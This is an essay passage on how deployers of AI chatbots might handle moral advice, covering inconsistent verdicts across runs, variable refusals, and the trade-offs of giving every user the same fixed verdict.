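Krügel and colleagues have wavered on whether AI systems should withhold moral advice. In their January 2023 preprint, *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, they described rules that stop an AI system from answering as "a questionable remedy". In the version published that April, they said that chatbots should decline questions that require a moral stance and ideally give arguments on both sides. In the follow-up, they warned that moral questions are so common in everyday decisions that a chatbot that always declined them would be "fairly useless". Throughout, they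 have preferred teaching users about the limits of AI. Education would help, but it takes years, and deployers have to decide now how their systems respond.

#### Refusals that vary

Decisions to withhold a verdict can be as inconsistent as the verdicts themselves. A deployer might have the system answer each question five times in the background and show a verdict only if all five answers agree. If the system gives one verdict 90% of the time and the opposite verdict 10% of the time, all five answers would agree 59% of the time. If two users asked that question, there would be a 48% chance that one got a verdict and the other got a list of considerations.

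Existing assistants may already vary in whether they give a verdict, since some free-form replies in the study of Reddit dilemmas gave one and others didn't. Krügel and colleagues add that a chatbot may fail to recognise a moral question. For example, it may recognise the trolley problem as a moral question but not "How do I get Mum to sign the care home forms?"

The deployer can reduce this variation by deciding in advance when the assistant should qualify or withhold advice. It can use its pre-release tests to list the kinds of question on which the assistant's verdicts change too often, and instruct the assistant to handle each kind in a set way. The assistant will still fail to recognize some of these questions because of their wording, so the tests should count how often it withholds advice as well as how often it changes its verdict.

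### The same response to the same question

A deployer could avoid contradictory verdicts more simply by choosing one and giving it to everyone. If 1,000 people ask the son's question with the same facts and each gets a fresh run, about 600 will be told "permissible" and 400 "wrong". Some will move their mothers and others won't, even though their situations are the same.

Giving users different verdicts on the same question at random seems unfair. Krügel and colleagues describe consistency as an uncontroversial requirement for a moral adviser, and most people would object if a hospital's ethics committee decided by lottery what to tell each family. Random verdicts do give every user the same chance of each answer, and equal chances are a good way to share something scarce, such as a single kidney. But advice isn't scarce, and the deployer can just as easily give everyone the same answer,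 so it needs a reason not to.

A deployer that stores one verdict and gives it to everyone hides the system's doubt. Two siblings could both ask, both hear "permissible", and take the matching answers as confirmation. If the verdicts varied at random, the siblings could at least discover the problem by comparing answers.

A fixed verdict also makes the answers either all right or all wrong. If the deployer has no idea which verdict is right, it should expect about 500 mistaken answers under either policy. But the actual number would be around 400 or 600 with random verdicts, and either none or all 1,000 with a fixed verdict. Anthropic's constitution raises a similar concern that, because all copies of a model share the same weights, their mistakes are correlated and add up. A society in which every family gets the same mistaken advice may also take longer to notice the mistake, because fewer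 families do otherwise and show how it turns out.

The balance changes if the deployer has good independent evidence. If the deployer is 80% confident that the move is permissible, always answering "permissible" is wrong for 200 people on average, while random verdicts are wrong for about 440. The 20% chance of error is within the limit, so the deployer should give that verdict to everyone who states those facts. It should also disclose that the system's runs were split and explain the basis for its confidence.

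Without such evidence, equal treatment requires giving everyone the same response, but that response need not include a verdict. The assistant can ask all 1,000 people the same questions about the doctor's opinion and the mother's consent, give them the same considerations on each side, and tell them that its verdict on these facts is unreliable. People who then supply different facts, such as whether the mother has agreed to move, should get different advice because they are no longer asking the same question.
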